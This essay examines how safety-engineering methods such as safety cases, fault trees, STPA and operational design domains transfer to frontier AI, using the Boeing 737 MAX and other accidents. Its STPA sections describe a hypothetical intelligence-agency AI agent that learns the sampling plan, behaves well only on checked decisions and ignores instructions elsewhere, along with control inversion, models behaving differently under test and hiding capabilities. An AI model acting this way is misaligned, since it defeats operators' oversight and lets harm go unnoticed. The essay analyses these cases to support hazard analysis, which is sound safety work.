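# What alignment research borrowed from safety-critical systems engineering, and what failed to transfer

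## How safety-critical systems are engineered

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Standard examples are aircraft flight controls, car brakes and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) dates the discipline of system safety to the 1950s, when aerospace machines became too complex for engineers to explain an accident by a single chain of events. Engineers in these industries now follow a fairly settled sequence: they identify how a system could do harm, design against those harms, check what they have built, and write down their argument that it is safe so that others can challenge it.

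Since about 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, have borrowed parts of that sequence for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. This seems reasonable because a frontier model fits the basic definition of a safety-critical system in some deployments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). But the methods were developed for machines with a written specification, a known place of use and parts that break by accident. Whether a method transfers to AI depends on how much it relies on those conditions.

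*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarizes the traditional process in eight steps. Bloomfield and Rushby write as outsiders to AI, but they were among the first to propose the structured safety case, the document that completes the process. Their example of a typical failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

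### The eight steps

The process starts with a description of the system's environment. For an autopilot, that means the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people in the cockpit. For MCAS, the most important item was a small vane near the nose that measures angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged one of these vanes on a US aircraft.

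System requirements come second. They state what effect a system must or must not have on the world around it, but not how the system should achieve that. "Hold the altitude within this range" is a requirement for an autopilot. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The requirement for MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, was to reduce that tendency.

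The next step is hazard analysis. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system must prevent, such as a crash. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. An aircraft that pitches down without a command from the crew is in a hazardous state. The pilots may have time to recover at cruising height, but they may not just after take-off. Boeing's engineers identified this hazard in their analysis. They listed it as "uncommanded MCAS" operation, up to the full movement the software could order, and graded it "major", the second-lowest of four grades that ran from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". The "major" grade covers effects such as a heavier workload for the crew or some loss of control capability.

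The fourth step is to write safety requirements based on the grade. These constrain the system, limit how often it may fail, and set how much backup it needs. On a civil aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of the whole fleet of that type, and no single fault may cause it. The requirements for a "major" hazard are milder. Because the MCAS hazard was graded "major", Boeing's engineers did not have to make MCAS compare two sensors. Every MAX carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

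Requirements validation, the fifth step, means showing that the safety requirements are the right ones and deal with every identified hazard. Engineers repeat this step until they find no new hazards, because fixes introduce hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if engineers add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay, they must then ask what happens when that system fails.

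The engineers then write the system specification, which states how the system must behave to meet the requirements. In essence, the specification for MCAS, as Boeing first delivered it, covered flight by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS was to move the horizontal stabiliser (the adjustable surface at the tail) to bring the nose down. It was to stop if the pilot used the trim switches. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, it was to move the stabiliser again.

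The seventh step is verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification and safety requirements. In aviation, engineers do this mainly by reviewing code by eye, running programs that inspect it for errors, and testing it at length. Mathematical proof plays a small part. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. Verification is easily confused with requirements validation, which means checking whether following the specification would keep people safe. Machine-learning researchers add to the confusion by using "validation" for a check on data held back from training.

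The last step is the assurance case, or safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to establish both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, an engineer might be 95 per cent confident that a critical failure will occur less than once in a billion hours, and so expect such claims to be wrong one time in twenty. The nearest counterpart for MCAS was the safety assessment that Boeing prepared for its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reader could not have effectively reviewed that document by itself, or understood how MCAS connected with other systems.

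### From a bad sensor to two crashes

Boeing graded an MCAS misfire as "major" because it assumed the crew would notice at once, counter it with the trim switches or the control column, and, if it kept happening, run the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop.

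The tests did not simulate the cause, a vane that reads too high. That fault also throws off the airspeed and altitude displays on the vane's side of the cockpit, so it triggers warnings that the two sides disagree, along with the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to signal a stall. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written safety assessment had considered how all of these together would affect a crew's ability to pick the right procedure.

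The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air MAX flight to Jakarta. A newly fitted vane read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side, and MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots struggled with it until a third pilot, riding in the spare seat, worked out what was happening and told them to cut electrical power to the trim. The plane landed safely. The captain then reported several of the alerts but not the use of the cut-out switches. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

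Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 is the more troubling case for Boeing's assumption because its crew did find the cut-out switches. Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. After two MCAS inputs the pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data are consistent with their using them. This remedy had looked adequate in a simulator, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots could not retrim it. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again, and the aircraft dived.

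Some Boeing employees had anticipated parts of this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding internally but did not give it to the FAA. In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement it could command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing tested pilots in the simulator again but did not change the grade. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight.

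In the eight-step process, an engineer who finds a possible hazard while working on the specification reports it to the systems engineers, and requirements validation reopens. Participants in a Boeing review meeting that same month did discuss a falsely high reading, but they decided that other systems would react to the failure, that the effect of MCAS was small by comparison, and that nothing needed to be redesigned.

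The FAA might have caught the mistake, but by then it had handed most of the checking to Boeing. Under a long-standing arrangement, selected employees of a manufacturer do certification work on the regulator's behalf. By November 2016, four months before it approved the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing that December, and approval of the second in January, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections.

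Delegation is only part of why the FAA's engineers let those analyses go. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, since calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Some of the information the FAA received did call MCAS new, but it came in fragments that went to separate groups. Of the 88 papers written during certification to examine particular features of the aircraft, none dealt specifically with MCAS.

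AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established certification processes, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House committee's staff concluded more harshly that a regulatory system that could pass such an aircraft was broken. This matters to anyone considering the process for another field, because the eight steps are only as good as the willingness of the people carrying them out to accept inconvenient findings.

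### Why accidents trace to requirements

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure of verification. They trace all the failures to problems in requirements validation, which may in turn stem from a poor understanding of the environment, a missed hazard or a failing organisation.

Another year of testing Boeing's MCAS software against its specification would not have exposed the flaw, because the software behaved as specified. On the accident flights, it received a high angle-of-attack reading and trimmed the nose down. The flaw was in the specification, which was wrong about what would happen to an aircraft with a broken vane and an overloaded crew. In the similar case of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, French investigators concluded that the stream of failure messages had not let the pilots diagnose blocked airspeed probes or connect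 the messages with the procedure they needed.

There is still some reason to doubt the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby present it as the industry's experience and do not go through the accidents one by one. The category is also broad. If validation means having dealt with every hazard, then almost any crash in which the software ran as written counts as a validation failure. Even the MAX does not fit perfectly. The House committee's staff note that the two dives violated Boeing's internal design requirements for MCAS, and a strict reader could call that a verification failure, since the system did not meet a written requirement. The problem most likely went unnoticed because nobody had tested the sensor fault with its full effects, which traces it back to the earlier steps. The diagnosis therefore holds up, though the line between validation and verification failures is less sharp than Bloomfield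 and Rushby suggest.

In a mature industry, people can reliably check a product against its specification. Writing good safety requirements is extremely difficult, in Bloomfield and Rushby's experience, and hazard analysis is harder still; both depend on human skill. A field that spends nearly all its effort testing the finished product is working on a problem that aviation has largely solved.

### Why regulators do not certify software by itself

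The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. It considers a program only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane, because the harm a program can do depends on what it is connected to.

Boeing used a system called MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker, before putting one on the 737 MAX. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had limited power over it, and the pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. A certificate declaring MCAS safe because of its record in the tanker would not have shown an airline whether it was safe in the MAX.

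Engineers expect disciplined coding, careful version control and thorough testing in software, whatever its use. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to expecting good metal in a component, which doesn't by itself make a wing safe. They find that most discussion of AI assurance is about such general qualities. Researchers measure the qualities of a model and say much less about the system around it or the hazards of any specific use.

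Engineers use "safety" for harm that a system may do to its environment, and "security" for harm that the environment may do to the system. AI researchers use "safety" for a wider range of harms. If someone manipulates a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, AI researchers call the whole episode a safety problem. An engineer would call the attack on the chatbot a security problem and the resulting harm to the outside world a safety problem, and might assign them to different specialists.

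Official commitments on AI safety can be narrower than the term suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul concentrate on malicious users of very powerful future systems. The commitments give little attention to ordinary failures of fairly good AI, such as bad advice repeated on a vast scale, which can happen without malice.

### What machine learning and generality each break

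Bloomfield and Rushby identify two problems with AI, which have different causes. The first affects any system built on machine learning. Engineers of conventional software can explain how it works and use that explanation to argue how it will behave. A learned model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can yet give a comparable account of what it will do in every circumstance. This undermines both the system specification and verification, because engineers have no full description to write down and nothing precise to verify against.

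The second part applies to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Their makers do not know where they will be used. The same model may draft legal letters and operate a company's servers, and the hazards of these two uses have almost nothing in common. Without a definite environment, the maker cannot carry out the first five steps, which include listing what the system must do to its surroundings, finding the hazards, and setting and validating safety requirements. The paper concludes that this work falls to whoever builds an application on top of the model, and that the model's maker should ask which general claims would be most useful to those builders.

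Taken together, the two show that a frontier model has trouble at seven of the eight steps. The eighth step is the assurance case, which has to be built from whatever comes out of the other seven.

The remaining option is to test the model from the outside, by trying random inputs, having people attack it to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), or checking that small changes to a question don't change the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods deliver "very low confidence" and that more of the same will not be enough, because critical systems need failure rates orders of magnitude lower than everyday ones, which requires entirely different development methods. They also sharply criticise the usual remedy of training the model further to remove bad behaviour once a developer finds it. This relies on the same poorly understood component to keep itself in check, which they liken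 to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would prefer simple, well-understood guards around the model.

The second half of the diagnosis may be too pessimistic. A company that sells its own coding assistant knows a lot about where the assistant runs and what it can access, so it could analyse that product's hazards now. Bloomfield and Rushby partly concede this when they propose applying all eight steps to a set of representative applications.

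In another respect, they may be too optimistic. The internal fault they mention is hallucination, a confident falsehood, and the external threat is the rogue user. Neither covers a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. MCAS could not distinguish a simulator from a real flight, so the engineers testing it did not have to consider whether it was behaving differently because of the test. The eight steps all depend on the unstated assumption that a system does not change its behaviour when it is tested.

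### How the two communities met

The two fields were in contact before the current wave of AI. In 1988, Bloomfield and a co-author wrote for the nuclear industry about the assurance of AI software, and Rushby covered the same subject in a report for NASA.

The recent wave began around 2022 with people trained in system safety. Dobbe took seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, and applied them to AI. One is that good model performance is neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. Another is that designers should expect operators to understand a system differently than designers do, much as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Dobbe also used the MAX as an example, emphasizing money, concealment and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, worked with OpenAI staff on a hazard analysis of code-writing models,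 and Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues studied how engineers' hazard methods could serve teams that build machine-learning products. Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford came to AI from aircraft collision avoidance and brought automated methods of searching for failures.

In 2024, two groups of AI researchers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed using safety cases for frontier models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) started a research programme on them. British nuclear regulation had used safety cases formally since 1965. Bloomfield and Rushby presented their eight steps at a conference the institute held in Berkeley that November. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks. However, assurance specialists such as Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions leave out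 much of what made the originals work.

A few people assess drones or ground robots for a living and also work on the risks of advanced AI. In both jobs, they encounter machines that follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. AI researchers call this specification gaming. It is the reason safety engineers argue at length over the wording of a robot's operating limits.

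## Hazard analysis of AI systems

In specification gaming, no part of the system breaks, so it is hard to analyze with traditional hazard analysis, which starts from the parts of a machine and the ways each one can fail. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to also find hazards that arise without a component failure. STPA is an obvious candidate for AI, where many of the outcomes people worry about involve software running without a fault.

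### What fault trees and failure-mode tables miss

Aerospace engineers most often use fault trees. They put an accident, such as a tank explosion, at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They join events with "and" if the accident needs all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. Then they estimate the probability of each fault at the bottom and use these estimates to calculate the probability of the accident. If an explosion requires two independent valves to stick, and each sticks once in a thousand uses, the calculated chance of an explosion is one in a million.

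Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers list each component or step, write down how it could fail and what would follow, and score each failure. In the car industry, they rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings, so a failure rated 8, 3 and 5 scores 120. They address the failures with the highest results first.

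Both methods suit parts that wear out at known rates. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) explains why they suit software badly. A program does not fail at random, so analysts usually leave it out of the tree or assume it never fails. Launch analysts treat human error just as crudely, commonly assuming one mistake in every thousand critical routine tasks, whether or not the operator's controls make sense.

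On its first flight in 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course after forty seconds and exploded. Its main and backup navigation units ran the same software, which came from the Ariane 4. The backup could not protect against a mistake that both units shared, although an engineer drawing a fault tree would have counted it as protection.

A system can go wrong even when none of its components fails. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered the ground. The legs produced a false signal when they unfolded. Engineers expected that signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the programmers had started the landing check early to even out the load on the processor. As a result, the engines shut down 40 metres above the ground. Another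 example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson argues that safety depends on control. A pilot, a computer or a regulator gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it, and accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits. Leveson calls this model of accidents STAMP. STPA is the procedure for applying it before anything has gone wrong.

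There is some evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods. Rising and Leveson report that analysts who applied it to Japan's HTV cargo spacecraft found every hazard in NASA's existing fault tree, and also crew mistakes, late activation commands and wrong instructions from the ground. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found more in every comparison, and at lower cost. Leveson has an obvious stake in that summary, but it is hard to dismiss the trials in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause.

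### The four stages of STPA

Leveson and Thomas teach the method using an airliner's wheel brakes as an example. Analysts first agree on the losses, such as loss of life, and the hazards, such as an aircraft slowing too little after landing. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the aircraft must slow at a set rate within a set time of touchdown.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. The flight crew commands a brake computer, which commands the brakes, and the feedback includes wheel speeds and the weight on the wheels. Every controller also has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. A pilot's process model is mental, while the brake computer's may be a stored value recording whether the aircraft has landed. The diagram shows who can send commands to whom, but does not assume that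 the commands will be followed.

In the third stage the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would create a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller does not give the command. The crew has armed the automatic brake, and it does not engage on landing.
- The controller gives the command when it should not. The brake engages during a normal take-off.
- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Braking starts too many seconds after touchdown.
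- The command lasts for the wrong duration. Braking stops before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

STPA does not assign probabilities to these unsafe commands, and analysts keep a command on the list even when there is a backup brake. Leveson and Thomas also state that the four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe.

The last stage is to work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might have no effect. In one accident described in the handbook, software on an airliner blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. It relied partly on wheel speed to detect this. On a very wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software's process model was wrong and still had the aircraft in the air. The software kept the reversers locked even though the pilots had given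 the right command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

### An AI agent that reads chats for an intelligence agency

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through all four stages for an invented AI system. In the scenario, a national intelligence agency suspects some people of terrorist intentions. It obtains their group chats from a messaging company through a legal intercept and has an AI agent read them. The agent can also use the internet, news feeds and other national intelligence to detect euphemisms and follow context. If it detects that someone is planning a bombing, it flags the chat to a human intelligence officer. The system records the chats it does not flag so that supervisors can check a sample.

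The system boundary includes the agent, the officers who receive its flags, and the human operators who supervise the whole process. The agency cannot control whether somebody builds a bomb, but it has some control over whether it notices. Barrett and colleagues therefore name one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat.

In the control structure, the operators are the controllers, and the agent and the officers together form the controlled process. The operators can retrain the agent, rewrite its standing instructions, change which terms trigger a flag, or require extra screening before officers act on a flag. They get feedback by reading samples of flagged and unflagged chats and by comparing the agent's flags with what they learn about bomb plots from other sources.

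Each of the four types yields an unsafe command. The operators might leave an inadequate agent in service, update an agent that needed no update, act too late, or withdraw the agent and then reinstate it, wrongly believing it is safe. The first is the most instructive to follow because its possible causes are found in every part of the loop.

Some causes lie with the operators. They may be unable to define good performance, or they may depend on the agent so heavily that they keep it running despite its errors. They may also miscalculate its error rate from the samples. Their picture of the agent may be out of date because the suspects have switched to new coded language. Even the right decision may take effect too late, since software changes need testing and approval while the suspects' language keeps evolving.

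Other causes lie with the agent. In one scenario, its developers trained it to value privacy highly, so it does not flag chats when a flag would identify the people involved. In another, it knows enough about the sampling method to predict which of its decisions the operators will check. It performs well on those and ignores the operators' instructions elsewhere. The operators calculate its performance on the sample correctly, see a good record and keep using the agent, and a bomb plot goes unnoticed. An engineer could derive from this the requirements that the agent have no access to the sampling plan and no ability to alter the stored chats.

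Obeying its operators can make an agent less safe. In another scenario, the agent has learned patterns that indicate a bomb plot better than the operators' chosen terms do. The operators notice that it has stopped flagging some of those terms and order it to resume, which makes a missed threat more likely. An analyst who checked only whether the agent follows instructions would wrongly judge obedience to be the safer behavior here.

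Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of prompts to help others with the fourth stage. It links traits of AI, such as deception, speed, or awareness of its situation, to the places in a control loop where they could cause trouble. Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use and many of its rows relevant to the agency. This was a modest test, since they wrote both the table and the case and did not compare the table with any other method.

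The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers only one simple loop, in which humans control a system that contains an AI, and only while that system is in operation. The analysis leaves out malicious humans, the managers and regulators above the operators, AI agents that collude across systems, and AIs that act as controllers. The paper does not try to solve alignment or settle whether anyone should build more capable systems, and it leaves open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. If no effective control structure is possible for such an AI, the paper suggests, applying the method might at least help its designers see that they should not build it.

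### Codex, image generators and Google's outages

OpenAI tried a hazard analysis on Codex, a language model that writes computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported the first findings and cited Leveson. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then set out the full procedure, which is closer to a military risk assessment than to Leveson's STPA.

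"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" begins by measuring what Codex could do, because nobody yet knew how such a model would fail. Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. The paper then rates each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Besides the usual injuries and damage, it covers harms that language models can cause, such as discrimination, manipulation and consequential errors of judgement. The combined rating determines what managers must do. Code that encodes bias against some group was rated 2B, which means "stop operations and rectify immediately". Usage policies and other controls lowered the rating to 2C, which leaves the decision to upper management.

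Khlaaf and colleagues considered the hazard that Codex might help hostile states or groups build weapons or aerospace systems. They rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write code beyond narrow, tightly specified problems. Today's coding models are well past that limit, so the rating is out of date. A 1E hazard is acceptable if management reviews it, but a more likely 1D hazard is undesirable and a 1C hazard is unacceptable. Khlaaf and colleagues did foresee that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and they prescribed continuous evaluation of its capabilities. Their rating after controls, 3E, is harder to defend. It lowers the severity by two grades, but the main controls limited how much code a user could generate, which would not make a finished weapon any less deadly.

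The framework lists broad sources of hazard, such as "application" or "regulatory and legal oversight". Heidy Khlaaf, the paper's lead author, later judged these too general to lead analysts systematically to particular hazards (*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the older and newer methods by applying both a failure-mode table and STPA to systems that generate images from text. The analyses followed workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts, and covered how developers prepare training data, how they build the model into a product, and how artists use it. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

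For the training data, each method yielded 22 entries, but the entries differed. The failure-mode table covered the filters that remove unwanted material well. For example, it showed that a filter for non-English text might also delete new English words used by particular social groups, leaving artists from those groups with a model that lacked their vocabulary. STPA revealed many of the same problems, as well as problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethical and legal standards might send the product team their filtering requirements too late to be used, and no test of the finished model would reveal that cause.

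Rismani and colleagues call the work illustrative, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The lead author ran both analyses on the same material, so findings from one could have influenced the other.

The best evidence of STPA's practical value comes from Google and concerns service outages. Google's reliability engineers piloted STPA on the company's own software, and Falzone and Thomas described the pilot in 2021. According to the result quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but it refers to real incidents.

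Google has continued its work with STPA. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that the company's engineers spent fifteen years mostly making systems behave as designed, and now also need to ask whether the design is correct. In aviation terms, they are adding requirements validation to verification. In March 2026, two Google staff members were still teaching STPA at an MIT workshop with one of the handbook's authors.

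AI companies had not adopted anything comparable for their models by September 2025, according to Mylius. The safety frameworks some had published mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify risks, but described no systematic method. Mylius also tried STPA on a frontier AI system and found that it identified causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

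### How far the method transfers

Analysis of the organisation around a model transfers well. An analyst needs to know who can withdraw the agent, who sees its error rate and how long a change takes to approve, none of which requires understanding the neural network. Rismani and colleagues found the problem of late requirements without detailed information about the model. Such analysis also takes fairly little work. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), three people needed about 50 hours, at roughly an hour a week, to analyse a programme that teaches staff about generative AI.

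The method is harder to apply when an AI is both a controller and a controlled process. An airliner's brake computer already has this double role, since it takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes. But Leveson and Thomas note that control usually involves supervision by someone with better information or more ability to judge, and an AI agent may reverse this. The chat-reading agent determines which conversations the officers look at, and in some scenarios it also shapes the evidence the operators use to judge it. The diagram shows commands going down to the agent, but much of the influence may go up from it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as control inversion, but their scope excludes AI controllers, so their worked example does not test an AI in this double role.

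Learned goals are also harder to check than coded rules. An engineer who suspects that a brake computer has the wrong rule for detecting a landing can read the code, but the goals a model acquired in training are not written down anywhere. Barrett and colleagues reasonably list the possibilities that the agent values privacy over flagging or has some goal of its own, but an analyst has no reliable way to inspect the agent and rule these out. The entry "the agent has other goals" could go beside almost every command in the diagram, so it gives an engineer little to act on unless someone works out what the agent could do to pursue those goals there.

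Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA already handles people, who are also opaque and sometimes deceive. They point out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively far more capable than the executive. They concede that AI may differ in speed and in how far deception can scale. The comparison is a persuasive reason to use STPA for listing causes but a weaker reason for confidence, because employers have long experience of how people misbehave and can draw on references, colleagues and the law.

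New capabilities can make any analysis out of date, as the Codex rating shows. STPA is less prone to that mistake because it has no likelihood scores to become outdated, and it keeps a catastrophic hazard on the list however improbable it looks. But a new capability can still make the diagram incomplete. If an update lets the chat-reading agent edit stored conversations, the agent can alter the operators' evidence through a path the analysts never drew. For ordinary systems, Leveson recommends reviewing the analysis whenever the system changes. With AI, the developer may not know about a relevant change, since some abilities appear without anyone designing them and a model may conceal others during testing.

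Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no technique, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The proof that there are only four types of unsafe command does not help much, because it covers only the commands that the analysts put in the diagram and the losses they chose at the start. Barrett and colleagues name only one loss in their example, a bomb explosion, so harm to an innocent person whom the agent wrongly flags is missing from the list, although people affected by false alarms appear later in one row of the results.

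Aviation engineers cannot prove that they have found every hazard either, but they can stop looking with some confidence because they have decades of accidents to learn from and new aircraft mostly resemble old ones. Rising and Leveson observe that learning from accidents works for standard designs in slow-moving industries, but much less well when technology changes quickly. Frontier AI is an extreme case of fast-changing technology, so its analysts may stop finding new hazards simply because they have run out of ideas.

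Barrett and colleagues suggest that practitioners could extend their table of prompts together and share it publicly, which would give AI something like the checklists that aerospace engineers compiled from past mishaps. Researchers could test whether such a table helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss by giving analysts the design of an AI system that has already failed, withholding the outcome, and seeing who finds the cause.

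## Operating limits for general-purpose models

Analysts have fewer hazards to find if a system may operate only in a few conditions. Makers of automated cars therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself safely, and analyse the hazards within it. If a car never drives itself at night, nobody has to work out how it would cope with a dark road. Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that people who build on general-purpose AI models should set similar limits. Much of the difficulty is finding someone who can enforce these limits on a model.

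### How automated cars stay within their limits

In June 2023 California gave Mercedes-Benz permission to sell cars with DRIVE PILOT, a system that drives while the person behind the wheel does something else. Its operational design domain, as announced by the California DMV (2023), allows it to drive only on designated highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. The domain excludes city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog.

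Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes a system that will not engage outside its operating domain, even if the driver tries to turn it on. If conditions change during a journey, the system prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on, places an emergency call and unlocks its doors. The engineers did not want to depend on someone who has just looked up from a screen, so the system never hands over control in an urgent, hazardous situation.

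This works because the car can measure most of the conditions in its domain. A later version, for speeds up to 95 km/h, has more than 35 sensors, and Mercedes-Benz says it locates the car to within a few centimetres.

Regulators are making operating limits a standard part of approval for driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the draft described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must state the geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users the system is designed for. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also keep monitoring the cars after deployment, and that the cars must drive at least as well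 as a competent human.

Like the Mars Polar Lander, a car can be dangerous within its operating domain even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests that the car industry had perhaps overlooked them before.

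Mercedes-Benz found, for example, that the broad white lines that mark pedestrian crossings in most countries also appear on Chinese highways, where they show drivers what distance to keep. A car with clean cameras, correct code and no broken parts could mistake them for a crossing and brake in fast traffic.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can redesign the car to handle a known hazardous situation, or exclude it from the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous situations, so they care about scenario coverage, a measure of how many kinds of situation they have tried.

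### A worst case that stands for the rest

A nuclear plant cannot avoid bad weather, and its designers cannot analyse every possible flood. They choose the largest credible one, justify the choice, and show that the plant would withstand it. The nuclear industry calls such a flood a design basis event. Bloomfield and Rushby describe design basis events as a way to bound an infinite set of possibilities, and give the biggest projectile that could hit a reactor building as another example. A design basis threat is the equivalent for deliberate attacks.

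Designing for the worst credible event works when events can be ranked by severity. A sea wall that holds back a ten-metre wave will hold back a five-metre one, so a single calculation covers every smaller wave. Someone must still judge what is credible, and can get it wrong. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one its operator had prepared for. Bloomfield and Rushby treat resilience beyond the design basis as a separate and harder problem, because it must cover both threats that experts dismissed and threats that nobody imagined.

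### Khlaaf's proposal

Khlaaf wrote the proposal in March 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, and it has been on the preprint server arXiv since June 2026. At the time of writing, most audits of AI systems examined a model's general properties regardless of where it would be used. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general-purpose model cannot be assessed this way, because each application has its own risks, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly do not certify software on its own, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

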